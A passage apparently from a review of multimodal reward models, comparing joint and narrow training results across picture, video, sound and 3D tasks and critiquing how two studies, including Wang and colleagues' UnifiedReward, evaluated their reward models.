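| Picture understanding | 54.7 | 59.6 | 45.8 | 60.2 |
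| Video understanding | 66.4 | 66.8 | 51.5 | 68.9 |
| Sound understanding | 69.8 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 70.6 |
| Picture generation | 45.4 | 41.5 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| Video generation | 43.9 | 48.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Sound generation | 56.0 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 3D generation | 49.7 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Picture editing | 54.2 | 56.3 | 60.3 | 59.0 |

Joint training produced one model that did well on every task, but it rarely beat the best narrowly trained version by much. The largest gains were 2.7 points on sound generation and about 2 on video understanding. On picture generation, video generation and picture editing, the jointly trained model did slightly worse than the version trained only on generation.

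The two studies conflict on whether judging written answers helps a model judge pictures and video. When Wang and colleagues added understanding tasks to the picture and video generation data, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.9% on picture generation and from 70.7% to 79.3% on video generation. Jin and colleagues made a similar addition and found small losses. The studies used different base models, data and benchmarks, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

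Written criteria mattered most for text. Without the pairs that included them, accuracy on text fell from 75.3% to 54.9%, while accuracy on sound generation stayed at 64.0%.

Neither group tested its reward model by searching against it and measuring the true quality of the result. Jin and colleagues' main experiments measure only how often the reward model agrees with human preferences between two given outputs. Wang and colleagues did train a generator with UnifiedReward, using it to pick good and bad examples from ten candidates. But they judged the generated pictures with other reward models, including PickScore and ImageReward, which may share its errors. A direct test would run best-of-N with either reward model at several values of N, and ask people to compare the selected pictures, clips or sounds with single samples from the same generator.
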